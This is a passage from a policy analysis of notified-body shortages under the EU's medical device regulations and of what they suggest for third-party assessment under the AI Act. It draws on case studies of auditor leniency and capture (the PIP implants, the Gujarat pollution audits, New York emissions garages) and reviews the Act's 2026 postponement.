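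Individual manufacturers still wait a long time. Of the notified bodies that had issued a combined certificate for a quality system and a product, 51 per cent reported that it took 13 to 18 months from signing a contract with the manufacturer, and 41 per cent that it took longer. In about a third of cases, the contract was signed more than two months after the application. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that the survey results published in August 2025 were much the same, so waiting times have not clearly improved.

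Diagnostics followed a similar course on a smaller scale. By February 2026, notified bodies had received 3,418 applications under the IVDR and issued 2,318 certificates.

### Why nobody knows the size of the backlog

The survey's notes show that subtracting certificates from applications gives a poor measure of the backlog. For devices in February 2026, the difference was 14,888.

The applications include 9,724 requests to change an existing certificate. Without these, the difference shrinks to about 5,200. But according to the same survey, only 9,664 of the certificates were first-time certificates. Comparing these with the applications that were not change requests gives a difference of about 13,500. The true backlog could be anywhere in this range. It could also be below it, because the totals still include applications that manufacturers withdrew or notified bodies refused, and one application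 can lead to several certificates.

Press reports have made the same mistake. In November 2022, BioWorld (2022) reported that pending applications outnumbered completed ones by more than four to one. That ratio matches the October 2022 row of the table, but the 8,120 applications in that row are all those ever submitted, including those that had already led to a certificate.

The durations are also less exact than they look. The Austrian National Public Health Institute asked the 53 bodies whether they had a system that could provide data on certification times, and only 17 said they did, so the others presumably estimated. Some questions also seem to have confused the bodies. In October 2024, 14 of them reported that between 76 and 99 per cent of their old clients had moved all their devices to the MDR. Eight months later only five reported this, although clients are very unlikely to have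 moved back.

Team-NB's survey is inconsistent on the number of certificates for diagnostics at the end of 2025, with one chart giving 2,104 and another 2,500.

The largest gap in the surveys is that they omit manufacturers who never applied. They do not count enquiries made before an application, so if a notified body told a small company by phone in 2021 that it was full, that refusal is not in the figures. The surveys also do not measure the quality of the assessments.

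### Who caused the delay?

Manufacturers and notified bodies give different accounts. In *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*, Gemmell (2026) summarises the manufacturers' complaints well: slow assessments, unpredictable delays, high costs, and interpretations that differ between countries. Gemmell works for InnoScot Health, which helps Scotland's health service develop inventions, and blames the backlogs on a shortage of notified bodies to handle a large number of complex applications.

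Team-NB (2023) also blamed manufacturers, writing that many were applying late and that many files were incomplete. It complained about regulators too, because notified bodies had to keep training their staff on new guidance, some of which came out quite late.

Each side has an interest in blaming the other, but the figures suggest that both were right at different times.

Until about 2022, the main problem was a shortage of notified bodies, caused by slow designation. There were only 18 at the end of 2020, so even a manufacturer with a perfect file could struggle to find one that was designated for its type of device and had time. Applying earlier would hardly have solved this, because for much of that period there were almost no bodies to apply to.

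A new body also had to find assessors with the experience that device law requires. At the end of 2025, notified bodies had the equivalent of 4,897 full-time assessment staff, of whom 854 had relevant clinical expertise. Without comparable figures for the early years, it is hard to separate the shortage of assessors from the shortage of bodies.

By 2025 there was little sign of a general staff shortage. In a survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute, 48 of 52 notified bodies for devices said they accepted new clients. Of the 524 reasons notified bodies had given for refusing device applications by February 2026, only 30 were insufficient resources. The most common was that the product fell outside the body's designation. A manufacturer of an unusual device may therefore still have trouble finding an assessor, even though most bodies have capacity.

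Some bodies have shrunk. Team-NB reported that its members had 8 per cent fewer assessment employees and 21 per cent fewer external contractors in 2025, the first fall in staff in more than ten years. The Commission-funded survey found that the number of assessment employees rose by 4 per cent in the second half of the year, while contractors fell by 11 per cent. That survey covers all the bodies and a shorter period, which may explain the difference. In both surveys, the bodies cut contractors first.

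The incomplete files are harder to interpret. A file counts as complete if the notified body can start reading it without first asking for missing documents. Team-NB's survey shows some improvement, with the share of bodies that considered less than a quarter of their files complete falling from 57 per cent in 2021 to 23 per cent in 2025. Yet in early 2026 nearly three quarters of all notified bodies for devices still found that at most half of their files were complete.

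Notified bodies attribute these paperwork errors to manufacturers' carelessness or inexperience. But if most applicants still get the paperwork wrong five years after a law took effect, the requirements may be unclear or may differ between notified bodies. Sending the same file to several bodies and comparing what each considers missing could test this. If they all named the same documents, the manufacturer would be at fault.

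Manufacturers also account for part of the waiting time. According to IPN, the August 2025 results showed that a file is with the manufacturer for 58 per cent of the time and with the notified body for 42 per cent. At that split, if the heart catheter took 18 months, its manufacturer would have spent about ten of them answering questions or producing evidence. The estimate comes from the notified bodies, which may have understated their own share, and it doesn't show whether all their questions were necessary.

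### The deadlines move

At first, old certificates could remain valid until May 2024 at the latest. In late 2022, more than 17,000 of them were due to expire by the end of 2024, according to BioWorld, and notified bodies had issued only about 2,000 certificates under the MDR. Hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found to be unsafe.

In March 2023 the EU therefore adopted Regulation 2023/607. It gave most implants and other devices in the highest risk class until 31 December 2027, and most other devices until 31 December 2028. The heart catheter, which is in the highest class, could stay on sale for over three more years.

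A manufacturer got the extension only if it applied to a notified body by 26 May 2024, signed a contract by 26 September 2024, and had a quality management system that met the MDR. It also could not significantly change the device's design or purpose, and the device had to remain safe and comply with the old law.

Team-NB welcomed the "generous extension" and was confident that its members could now process all the remaining certificates in time. But RAPS reported that Team-NB had also noticed that manufacturers seemed to be in less of a hurry, although notified bodies had room for more applications. In October, Team-NB (2023) announced that its members had jointly committed to providing enough time and staff. *Notified bodies concerned with lack of MDR/IVDR applications as deadlines approach* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reported that in May 2024, days before the application deadline, some manufacturers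 had still not moved their products to the new rules.

The survey figures largely confirm this. Notified bodies received about 900 device applications a month between the end of March and the end of August 2023, and about 670 a month over the next half-year. They received about 1,450 a month from March to June 2024, around the deadline, and about 500 a month over the following four months.

The application deadline got manufacturers to apply, but it did less to spread out the work. Manufacturers could apply without the full technical documentation and agree a timetable for submitting it, so many then delayed the documentation. At the end of 2025, 48 of the 52 bodies that assess devices told the Austrian National Public Health Institute that manufacturers were asking to submit files later. Nearly all of the 48 said that this disrupted their schedules, and for 20 of them it affected more than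 half of the files.

Late files waste assessors' capacity. If an assessor reserves March for a heart catheter and the file arrives in September, the assessor may have too little work in March and too much in September. A notified body also cannot plan its hiring around a backlog that includes files manufacturers have promised but not yet submitted.

Diagnostics went through the same cycle. The EU staggered the IVDR's deadlines in January 2022, and Regulation 2024/1860 then moved them to the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on the risk class. Application deadlines ran from May 2025 to May 2027, starting with the riskiest tests. Notified bodies received 195 applications in the four months to February 2025, 688 in the next four months, which included the first deadline, and 221 in the four months after that.

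The 2024 regulation also requires manufacturers to give notice, normally of six months, if they expect to stop supplying a device and this could seriously harm patients or public health. Before this rule, hospitals could learn of a shortage when an order failed to arrive.

### Products, launches and small companies

There is less evidence on how the shortage affected patients and manufacturers, and most of it comes from the industry. In a 2022 MedTech Europe survey, more than half of the responding companies planned to remove products from their range. According to RAPS, a later study by the consultancy EY for the Commission found that more than half of device companies in the EU had already reduced their ranges to cope with the complexity of the two regulations.

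These are counts of companies, so a company that drops one of its 400 types of scalpel counts the same as one that stops making the only catheter of its kind. Paediatric heart specialists have warned about losing the second sort of product, such as balloon catheters for newborns, which sell too few units to cover the cost of a new certificate.

The surveys also don't show why each product disappeared. Some manufacturers could not find a notified body, some decided that the certificate cost more than the product earned, and some may have been unable to prove that an old device was safe and effective, in which case the stricter rules worked as intended.

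The number of withdrawn certificates is no better a measure. Team-NB counted 1,090 in 2025, the most since 2016, but the reasons for withdrawal included companies changing notified body, closing down or refusing an audit.

About half of the companies in MedTech Europe's survey said they were giving the EU lower priority for first launches of new devices. The United States is the obvious alternative, since its regulator publishes its fees and has targets for review times. The companies were lobbying for changes to the MDR when they answered, and stated preferences are weaker evidence than actual launches. Still, the answer is plausible, because a start-up with two years of funding can hardly plan around an assessment that takes anywhere from 13 to 24 months.

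Long waits and high costs are probably worst for small companies, since the work on a file depends on the device, not on how many units the company sells. About 90 per cent of notified bodies' medical device clients are small or medium-sized, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute. Small companies can therefore find a notified body, but the figure excludes those that gave up looking.

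Public figures on cost are poor. Only 16 of the 53 bodies had a system that could provide data on the cost of certification.

### The reform of December 2025

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to change both regulations. Certificates currently last at most five years, after which the notified body must reassess the device. Trevino writes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the reform would end these fixed cycles and make notified bodies' timelines more predictable.

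Ending the fixed renewal cycles would free a lot of assessment capacity. Notified bodies issued about 7,000 device certificates in the year to October 2025. Under the present rules, these would be due for renewal around 2030, just after the last of the old devices had finished their first assessment.

Four days earlier, the European Commission had published a separate draft that set maximum times for each step of a certification, a change or a renewal. The draft also provided for clock-stops, periods that do not count towards the limit. These are needed because a notified body cannot finish on time if the manufacturer takes four months to answer a question. But if the manufacturer accounts for more than half of the waiting time, limiting the notified body's time can shorten the total by less than half.

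Manufacturers generally support the reform. MedTech Europe welcomed many of the changes for diagnostics and wanted some strengthened, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*. *MDR-Reform*, a statement by the German industry association Pharma Deutschland, put the potential savings at €3.3 billion a year and praised improvements on fees and classification.

The notified bodies are more critical. Team-NB considers the reform's own transition periods too short, Taylor (2026) reports in *Euro Roundup*, and the experience since 2017 gives it good reason to worry. The German testing companies object to the reform's content. TÜV-Verband's July 2026 statement, *Medizinprodukte*, warned that the reform would largely abolish unannounced audits and reduce other controls. TÜV-Verband's members earn money from audits, but an unannounced visit can reveal things that a manufacturer would hide before an announced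 one.

The health committee supported the reform, but it was not yet law in early December 2026. Certificates therefore still expired after five years, and notified bodies had to plan for the renewals.

### How far AI resembles medical devices

The AI Act differs from the MDR in ways that make a shortage less likely in some areas and harder to manage in others.

The MDR started with more than 50 experienced organisations, and most of the delay came from designating them again. The position is better for AI in medical devices, where existing bodies may be able to use their temporary power, and worse for face recognition, which has no existing bodies. Designation could be quicker than under the MDR because the AI Act does not require joint assessments, but many of the authorities are new to the subject, and there will still be a delay between a designation and the first certificate.

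The MDR required new certificates for devices already on sale, which created most of the early demand for assessment. The AI Act largely exempts AI systems already on sale, so early demand should be much smaller.

When notified bodies fell behind, the EU could extend the old certificates and keep devices such as catheters in hospitals. A new face recognition system has no old certificate to extend, so its provider must wait unless the EU postpones the assessment requirement. A shortage of AI assessors would therefore mostly delay new systems and remove few existing ones.

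Under the IVDR, the share of diagnostics that need a notified body rose about tenfold. The AI Act leaves most Annex III systems to internal control, so total demand should be far lower, but it will fall on a few kinds of assessor. The experience with devices shows that concentrated demand can be a problem even when total capacity looks sufficient, since notified bodies most often refuse applications because the product is outside their designation.

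Almost 30 per cent of all medical device applications so far have been requests to change an existing certificate, even though most devices change slowly compared with software. If AI providers frequently retrain their systems in ways they have not described in advance, assessors could have more work after the first certificate than before it.

Applicants under the AI Act will probably behave as device manufacturers did. Like many manufacturers of diagnostics, most providers of biometric systems will be dealing with a notified body for the first time. In February 2026 only five of the 19 notified bodies for diagnostics reported that more than half of the files arrived complete. Providers will probably also apply late, as manufacturers did before each deadline, especially if they expect another postponement, which would not be unreasonable now that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules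 once.

For medical AI, the deadlines of the two laws also fall close together. The deadline for most implants and other devices in the highest class is seven months before the AI duties for products begin, and the deadline for most other devices is five months after. If manufacturers keep delaying their files, notified bodies will still be assessing the last of the old devices when the first applications with AI requirements arrive, and the same assessors who understand medical software will have to handle both.

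## Whether assessors paid by their clients can be trusted

The surveys of medical device bodies count certificates but do not measure the quality of the assessments behind them. That quality is open to doubt because the stadium provider chooses and pays its notified body, the Leipzig company. If the company refuses a certificate, it loses up to four years of surveillance fees and probably the work on the provider's next product. If it certifies a system it should have refused, it still gets paid and may never learn of the mistake, because the people the system wrongly stops are not the company's customers.

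An assessor's relationship with the client can distort a decision even without a bribe. An assessor who visits the same engineers every year may gradually adopt their view of which faults matter, a process known as capture.

Selling advice alongside assessment makes the conflict worse. A notified body that had designed the stadium provider's test plan would later have to judge its own work, and it could lose the advisory contract if it judged harshly. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved years of false accounts.

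Providers can also search for the most lenient notified body. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a company and presented its hip implant, modelled on one that had already failed in patients, to European notified bodies. At least one was prepared to approve the implant.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women worldwide. For years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved kind. The French authorities discovered this in 2010.

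PIP had appointed the German testing company TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In that period it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was using the wrong silicone.

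A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013, and TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that PIP deceived it. Nothing in the judgment suggests that TÜV Rheinland ignored signs of fraud to keep a client. The case is therefore better evidence of weak checks than of capture. A dishonest manufacturer could prepare for every visit, and the auditor relied on what it chose to show.

The Court of Justice ruled that the old device directive did not generally oblige a notified body to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but that a body that came across evidence of a problem had to take all necessary steps. This duty offers limited protection, because an auditor who never reads the business records is unlikely to come across such evidence. The trade publisher Informa Pharma Intelligence's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced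 Inspections* reported that the judgment left doubt about whether unannounced inspections were necessary at all.

The Court of Justice of the European Union also found that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, according to its press release *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017). National law determines whether a patient can claim damages from a careless body, and national courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In France, a commercial court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed this in 2015, and the highest court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by about 2,700 women, eleven years after the fraud came to light.

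Supervision changed faster than liability. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013* (2013) set out how notified bodies should carry out unannounced audits and recommended them at least every third year, but it created no new legal obligations. A regulation adopted the same day introduced joint assessments of notified bodies. The MDR then made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years. It also generally bars a lead auditor from auditing the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

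### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an assessor comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Highly polluting plants there must hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions on three visits and report them to the state regulator.

Gujarat already had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

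Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was 473 plants, and a randomly chosen half of them had to follow new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
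- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to the repeated ones earned more.

The researchers also had engineers repeat the measurements at some plants audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29 per cent of readings.

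Low prices explain part of this. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the samples and made up the missing numbers. The central fund paid 45,000 rupees per audit, which was more than the sampling cost.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Audit firms working under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully at plants under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the scheme. This finding also counts against the theory that auditors who are close to their clients cannot be impartial. Some cheating continued, as far more particulate readings still fell just below the limit than the engineers' measurements could justify.

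The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants. This estimate depends partly on a few extremely high readings in the comparison group, and shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1 per cent of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Plants had a reason to respond because the regulator punished the worst offenders, and had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment.

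The experiment measures only the combined effect of the package, because every plant in the treatment group got all the parts. There is weak evidence that the accuracy bonus and the re-checks each had an effect. Reported pollution at the treatment plants had declined for a year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began in the second year, but something else could have changed at the same time. At plants under the old rules, auditors became more accurate after engineers had recently re-checked another plant they audited under those rules.

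Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses who it is, the plant can choose a lenient one. If a lottery chooses the auditor but nobody re-checks the audits, the plant can pay the auditor on the side. A government that copied only central payment therefore could not expect the same results.

Assessments of AI systems are also harder to re-check. In Gujarat, an engineer could sample the same chimney and compare the two numbers. Competent assessors can disagree about the stadium system for good reasons, so a different conclusion from a second assessor would not prove that the first was lenient. But a re-check could show that the first assessor never ran a test described in the report, or that the report's error rates were wrong.

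### Competition among garages

New York State lets private garages test car emissions and fixes the price of the test. Garages therefore cannot compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010.

Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so this is equivalent to passing about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first competitor had about three times this effect, and further competitors added to it up to at least the fifth.

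Competition was not randomly assigned, so areas with more garages might differ in other ways. The researchers therefore looked for patterns that only cheating for customers would explain, and found three that together make a convincing case. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when others opened nearby. Nearly all of the effect came from cars built before 2001, for which the rules make a common trick easier. New garages reacted about four times as strongly to competition as established ones.

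Inspection firms have a motive to be lenient because they also sell repairs. A driver whose car fails is 11 per cent less likely to come back the following year, and a year of repairs is worth far more to the firm than a test. Inspectors mostly earn hourly wages, and earlier research found that those who change jobs adopt the pass rate of their new employer. Leniency therefore seems to come more from the firm's policy than from individual weakness, so training assessors in ethics would probably do little to reduce it.

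Cheating on a numerical limit leaves traces in the results. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found a sudden break in car emissions results at the legal limit. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed straight away. The AI Act sets no such limit, so a supervisor cannot look for suspicious results that only just pass.

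Biometric assessment will combine the conditions under which garages were most lenient. All its notified bodies will be new to the field, and an assessor can more easily be lenient when judging whether accuracy is "appropriate" than when running a computerised car test. Notified bodies can also set their own prices, so they may undercut each other until the fee no longer pays for proper testing, as happened in Gujarat. But a notified body decides on far fewer cases than a garage, so an authority can examine each case more closely.

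### Would fewer notified bodies be stricter?

If five organisations can assess face recognition, the stadium provider waits less but can also choose the least demanding one. A sole assessor can be strict without losing the provider to a competitor, but it has a long backlog and earns more if it finishes each file sooner.

The evidence on garages supports the concern about competition. Bennett and colleagues also cite a study of bond ratings, which found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Rating agencies are closer to notified bodies than garages are, because they are expert firms with reputations to protect and are paid by the companies they rate.

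There is much less evidence that scarcity leads to rushed work. Bennett and colleagues considered whether garages without competitors might keep their capacity low and create queues. Busy mechanics would then have less time to repair cars or manipulate the tests, so more cars would fail. At a notified body, haste probably leads to fewer failed assessments, because assessors who skip tests to save time find fewer faults.

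Among garages, the first competitor increased leniency the most. A second notified body would also do the most to help a provider stuck behind a single backlog. No number of notified bodies avoids both leniency and delay. Keeping the number low to protect quality would be a mistake, because it would delay every provider without showing whether the remaining assessors did their work.

Re-checks would catch both hasty and lenient assessments, however many assessment bodies there are, but they would take up scarce specialists' time. If an authority re-checked one assessment in five and each re-check took half as long as the original, this would add a tenth to total assessment time. That seems reasonable at the beginning, when nobody knows how good the assessors are.

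### Hiring tools in New York and online platforms in Europe

Two laws already require companies to pay for outside audits of algorithms. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must compare the software's results by sex, race and ethnicity every year, and the employer must publish a summary.

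For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the bias audit summaries required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found 18. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its software does. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and concluded that it had not created an effective system of audits, partly because it left unclear which tools it covers and who counts as an independent auditor.

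The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the enforcement in December 2025. The city agency in charge had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints in two years, probably because applicants rarely know that software rejected them.

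The main failure in New York was that audits did not take place, so the figures are little evidence of whether paid auditors were lenient. The AI Act has a similar weakness, because a company could avoid the notified body by describing its face recognition software as a tool that only confirms people's identity. None of the rules on assessors would prevent this, so a market surveillance authority would have to notice it.

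The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor may not sell the platform other services connected with the matters under audit in the twelve months before or after the audit. No auditor may serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

Large accounting firms such as Deloitte, EY and KPMG carried out most of the first audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. The consultancy FTI audited X, while the algorithm-testing specialist Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Most platforms received a negative conclusion on at least one obligation, so auditors paid by their clients do sometimes report faults.

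These reports are still weak evidence that a notified body would refuse a certificate. A platform that receives a negative conclusion has to explain how it will respond, but can stay online in the meantime. Without a certificate, the stadium provider could not sell its system at all, so it has more reason to put pressure on the assessor. The platform auditors also relied heavily on criteria that the platforms had set for themselves, because the law is vague about matters such as reducing risks to public debate. In some reports, the auditors gave no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating.

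*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses an economic model to explain why a company might pass every formal check and still do little to prevent harm. In the model, the company decides how open to make its system to inspection and how much to spend on preventing harm. More openness raises the risk of a penalty, so the company provides only as much as its customers demand. Its spending on prevention then depends on how likely an outsider is to find proof of harm.

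In the paper's worked example, the company makes less than 40 per cent of the ideal effort when customers cannot easily switch supplier and there is no independent audit. With easier switching and strong audit rights, it makes the full effort. The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes an independent auditor. For notified bodies, the model implies that independence does little good if the provider controls all the evidence, as PIP did.

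### Which failures the AI Act would catch

The AI Act has several articles meant to keep notified bodies honest. They differ in which of these failures they would catch:

| Article | Main rule | What it would catch | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 | The body must be independent of the provider and may not do consultancy that could conflict with its judgement | A body that advises the provider it assesses | Leniency to keep a client who pays ordinary fees |
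| 33 | The body answers for its subcontractors, who must meet the same requirements | A laboratory with financial ties to the provider | A provider that rejects strict subcontractors |
| 34 | The body must give its files to the notifying authority on request | Missing tests and poorly reasoned decisions | Facts that the provider kept out of the file |
| 36 | The authority must investigate doubts about a body and can suspend or withdraw its designation | A body whose failures have come to light | Failures that nobody reports |
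| 37 | The Commission can investigate too, and can act if the member state does not | A national authority that protects its own notified bodies | Failures that nobody reports |
| 45 | The body must tell its authority and other notified bodies about refused and withdrawn certificates | A provider that tries a second body after a refusal | A provider that gives up its application before the refusal |

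Article 31 is strongest on consultancy, where its rules cover the notified body, its top managers and its assessors. They do not mention a sister company that sells consultancy under the same brand. The general duty to protect impartiality probably limits such arrangements, but less clearly. The article also omits a rule from the 2008 template for product laws that the pay of managers and assessors may not depend on the number or results of their assessments. Each notifying authority could still ask applicants to meet this rule when it examines them.

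The gap in Article 45 is easy to exploit. If the Leipzig company hints that it will refuse the stadium system, the provider can withdraw its application and go to another body, which may never find out about the first application. Biometric providers have no duty to disclose withdrawn applications. Medical device law closes this gap by requiring manufacturers to disclose them and notified bodies to inform each other about them.

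Article 34 comes closest to the re-checks in Gujarat, because the authority can read the whole file behind a certificate. But the Act does not require authorities to read a set share of files, and reading a file reveals less than repeating a test. Medical device law is stricter here too, as it requires authorities to review a sample of their notified bodies' assessments.

None of these articles would reliably have exposed PIP. The equivalent fraud in AI would be submitting a carefully tested model for assessment and installing a cheaper one at the stadiums. Annex VII does not require periodic audits to be unannounced. An assessor could record a digital fingerprint of the certified model and compare it with that of the software running at a stadium on a match day. The check would take a few hours, and a notified body could require it in its contracts.

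A shortage of notified bodies weakens Articles 36 and 37. Suppose only three bodies can assess face recognition and an authority withdraws the designation of one. Its clients' certificates stay valid, normally for nine months, only if the authorities see no risk and another notified body accepts responsibility for the systems. An authority that knows the other two are full may hesitate to withdraw the designation, much as lawmakers hesitated to let old device certificates expire.

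Article 75(1e), which the European Union added in July 2026, is the rule that comes closest to changing who chooses the assessor. The Commission picks the notified body for systems under the AI Office, so a provider cannot go to the most lenient one. But the provider still pays, and the article does not require random selection or re-checks. The Gujarat experiment tested several changes together, so it cannot be used to estimate what this change would achieve alone. A public authority normally assesses police systems, so it has no paying client to please, though another part of the government may put pressure on it.

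### Accreditation, liability and reputation

Notified bodies answer that they have strong reasons to be careful. Accreditation bodies inspect them regularly, victims can sue them, and they could lose clients in every field they work in after a scandal.

Accreditation catches some problems. If an accreditation body finds that a company's auditors are advising clients or assessing systems they do not understand, it can suspend the company's accreditation. But it observes only a small number of assessments, and assessors know when they are being observed. Auditors in Gujarat also needed certification, which did not stop them from inventing measurements.

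Liability is a stronger incentive when a manufacturer goes bankrupt, because the notified body may then be the only party left with money. The PIP cases show that claims against a notified body are slow and uncertain, even when women have been physically injured and the fraud has been proven. A visitor whom the stadium system wrongly flags suffers a smaller harm, and would have to prove both that the system was faulty and that the Leipzig company should have noticed. Liability insurance protects victims, but it means a notified body pays only part of the cost of its mistakes.

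Reputation probably matters most to large testing companies. TÜV Rheinland works in dozens of industries, and a reputation for selling certificates would hurt its business in all of them. Yet it remained a notified body after the PIP scandal and received a designation under the MDR in 2019. A small new company that assesses only biometric systems has less to lose, like the new garages in New York.

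Reputation also works only if customers can tell strict bodies from lenient ones. Some buyers of face recognition, such as airports, may prefer a certificate from a body known to be strict. The EU database will show which notified body certified a registered system but not how often that body refuses a certificate, because under Article 45 notified bodies report refusals only to authorities and other notified bodies. Notified bodies confident in their strictness could publish their refusal rates, though a high rate might only mean that their clients submit poor files.

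## What can be done when there are too few assessors

Strict supervision can make notified bodies more reliable, but it does not shorten the queue for them. A government that expects a queue can exempt some providers from third-party assessment, delay the requirement, or help assessors process more files. So far the EU has relied mainly on delay.

### The postponement of 2026

In autumn 2025 the duties for Annex III systems were less than a year away, and neither the standards nor most of the national authorities were ready. On 19 November the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed that the duties begin only after the Commission had decided that standards or other support, such as common specifications or guidelines, were available. Providers of Annex III systems would then have six months to comply, and makers of Annex I products would have a year. Without such a decision,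 the duties would start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

The trigger did not depend on how many notified bodies existed. If the Commission had accepted guidelines as sufficient support, the stadium provider would have needed a certificate within six months, because a biometric provider cannot use internal control on the basis of guidelines. Six months is probably too short even to designate an assessor.

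The Parliament and the Council dropped the trigger and made the two fallback dates fixed, which the European Union said was needed for legal certainty and to avoid further delays. A fixed date helps a testing company decide when to hire. But lawmakers chose the latest dates the Commission's version allowed, so the duties cannot start earlier even if everything is ready by spring 2027. The Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and it came into force six days before the old deadline.

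The official reason was that late standards, guidance and national authorities would have made compliance much more expensive. The Commission also mentioned delays in designating conformity assessment bodies. It estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million for the whole proposal, which also changed many other rules.

The Commission prepared no impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no options it could meaningfully compare. This is hard to accept for the postponement, because the Commission could have compared a floating date with a fixed one, or a delay for all high-risk systems with a delay only for those that need a notified body. It also expected no effect on fundamental rights, since the requirements themselves stayed the same, but people go without the protection of those requirements during the 16-month delay.

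Consumer and civil society groups objected. A few days before the official proposal, 127 organisations called the Commission's plans, which also covered data protection law, the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, argued that the package mainly served large technology companies. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities acknowledged that preparations were late, but asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

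Part of the effect of a delay is permanent, because Article 111(2) exempts models already on sale when the duties begin. If companies launch 30 new biometric models a year, a 16-month delay lets another 40 onto the market without an assessment. This shortens the queue, but the people whom those systems misidentify are harmed.

The shortage of assessors cannot justify the delay for hiring tools or credit scoring, which never need a notified body. Supporters of the delay can answer that providers of these systems also lack standards and would have had to guess what the law expects. That is a fair point about accuracy and bias, which even experts disagree on how to measure. The argument is much weaker for duties such as keeping logs or telling customers about a system's known limits, which lawmakers could have started on time.

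Delay also penalises those who prepared early. If the Leipzig company had hired three AI specialists for August 2026 at €90,000 a year each, 16 more months without biometric clients would cost it €360,000. Its managers would probably then wait longer before hiring for the next deadline. An extension adds capacity only if somebody uses the time to build it, and many medical device makers sent their files later when their deadline was extended.

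Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, wants lawmakers to check such dates before adopting them. Lawmakers would have to estimate how long standards will take and how many assessment bodies have capacity, and establish whether new bodies need accreditation first. Orgalim proposes this for the European Product Act, the planned reform of the 2008 framework. The proposal comes too late for the AI Act's current dates. Manufacturers have an interest in long transition periods, but such a check would have exposed the problem with the Act's original dates before they became law.

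### Selling before the assessment is finished

Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority authorise a particular high-risk system for a limited period while its assessment is still under way. The authority can do this only for exceptional reasons of public security or to protect life and health, the environment, or important industrial and infrastructure assets.

The stadium provider would struggle to qualify, because a long wait for an assessor is not in itself an exceptional reason and keeping out banned fans is routine work. An airport facing a specific threat would have a better case.

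Before authorising a system, the authority must conclude that it meets the Act's requirements, which is what a notified body would have to determine. The authority needs much the same experts for this, so the work still has to be done, but by a public office. The authorisation is valid in only one country, and the Commission and the other member states have 15 days to object.

In an emergency, the police or civil protection authorities can start using a system before asking for authorisation. If authorisation is refused, they must stop at once and discard the results. Police forces could come to treat this exception as normal. To limit that risk, the Act requires a separate justification for each system. The authority that grants authorisations must also report them to the Commission and the other member states, although it may leave out sensitive operational details.

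For AI in products, only the exceptions in the product's own law apply. Medical device law has one for when public health or patients' health requires it, so an authority could authorise the tumour software if patients urgently needed it and no alternative existed.

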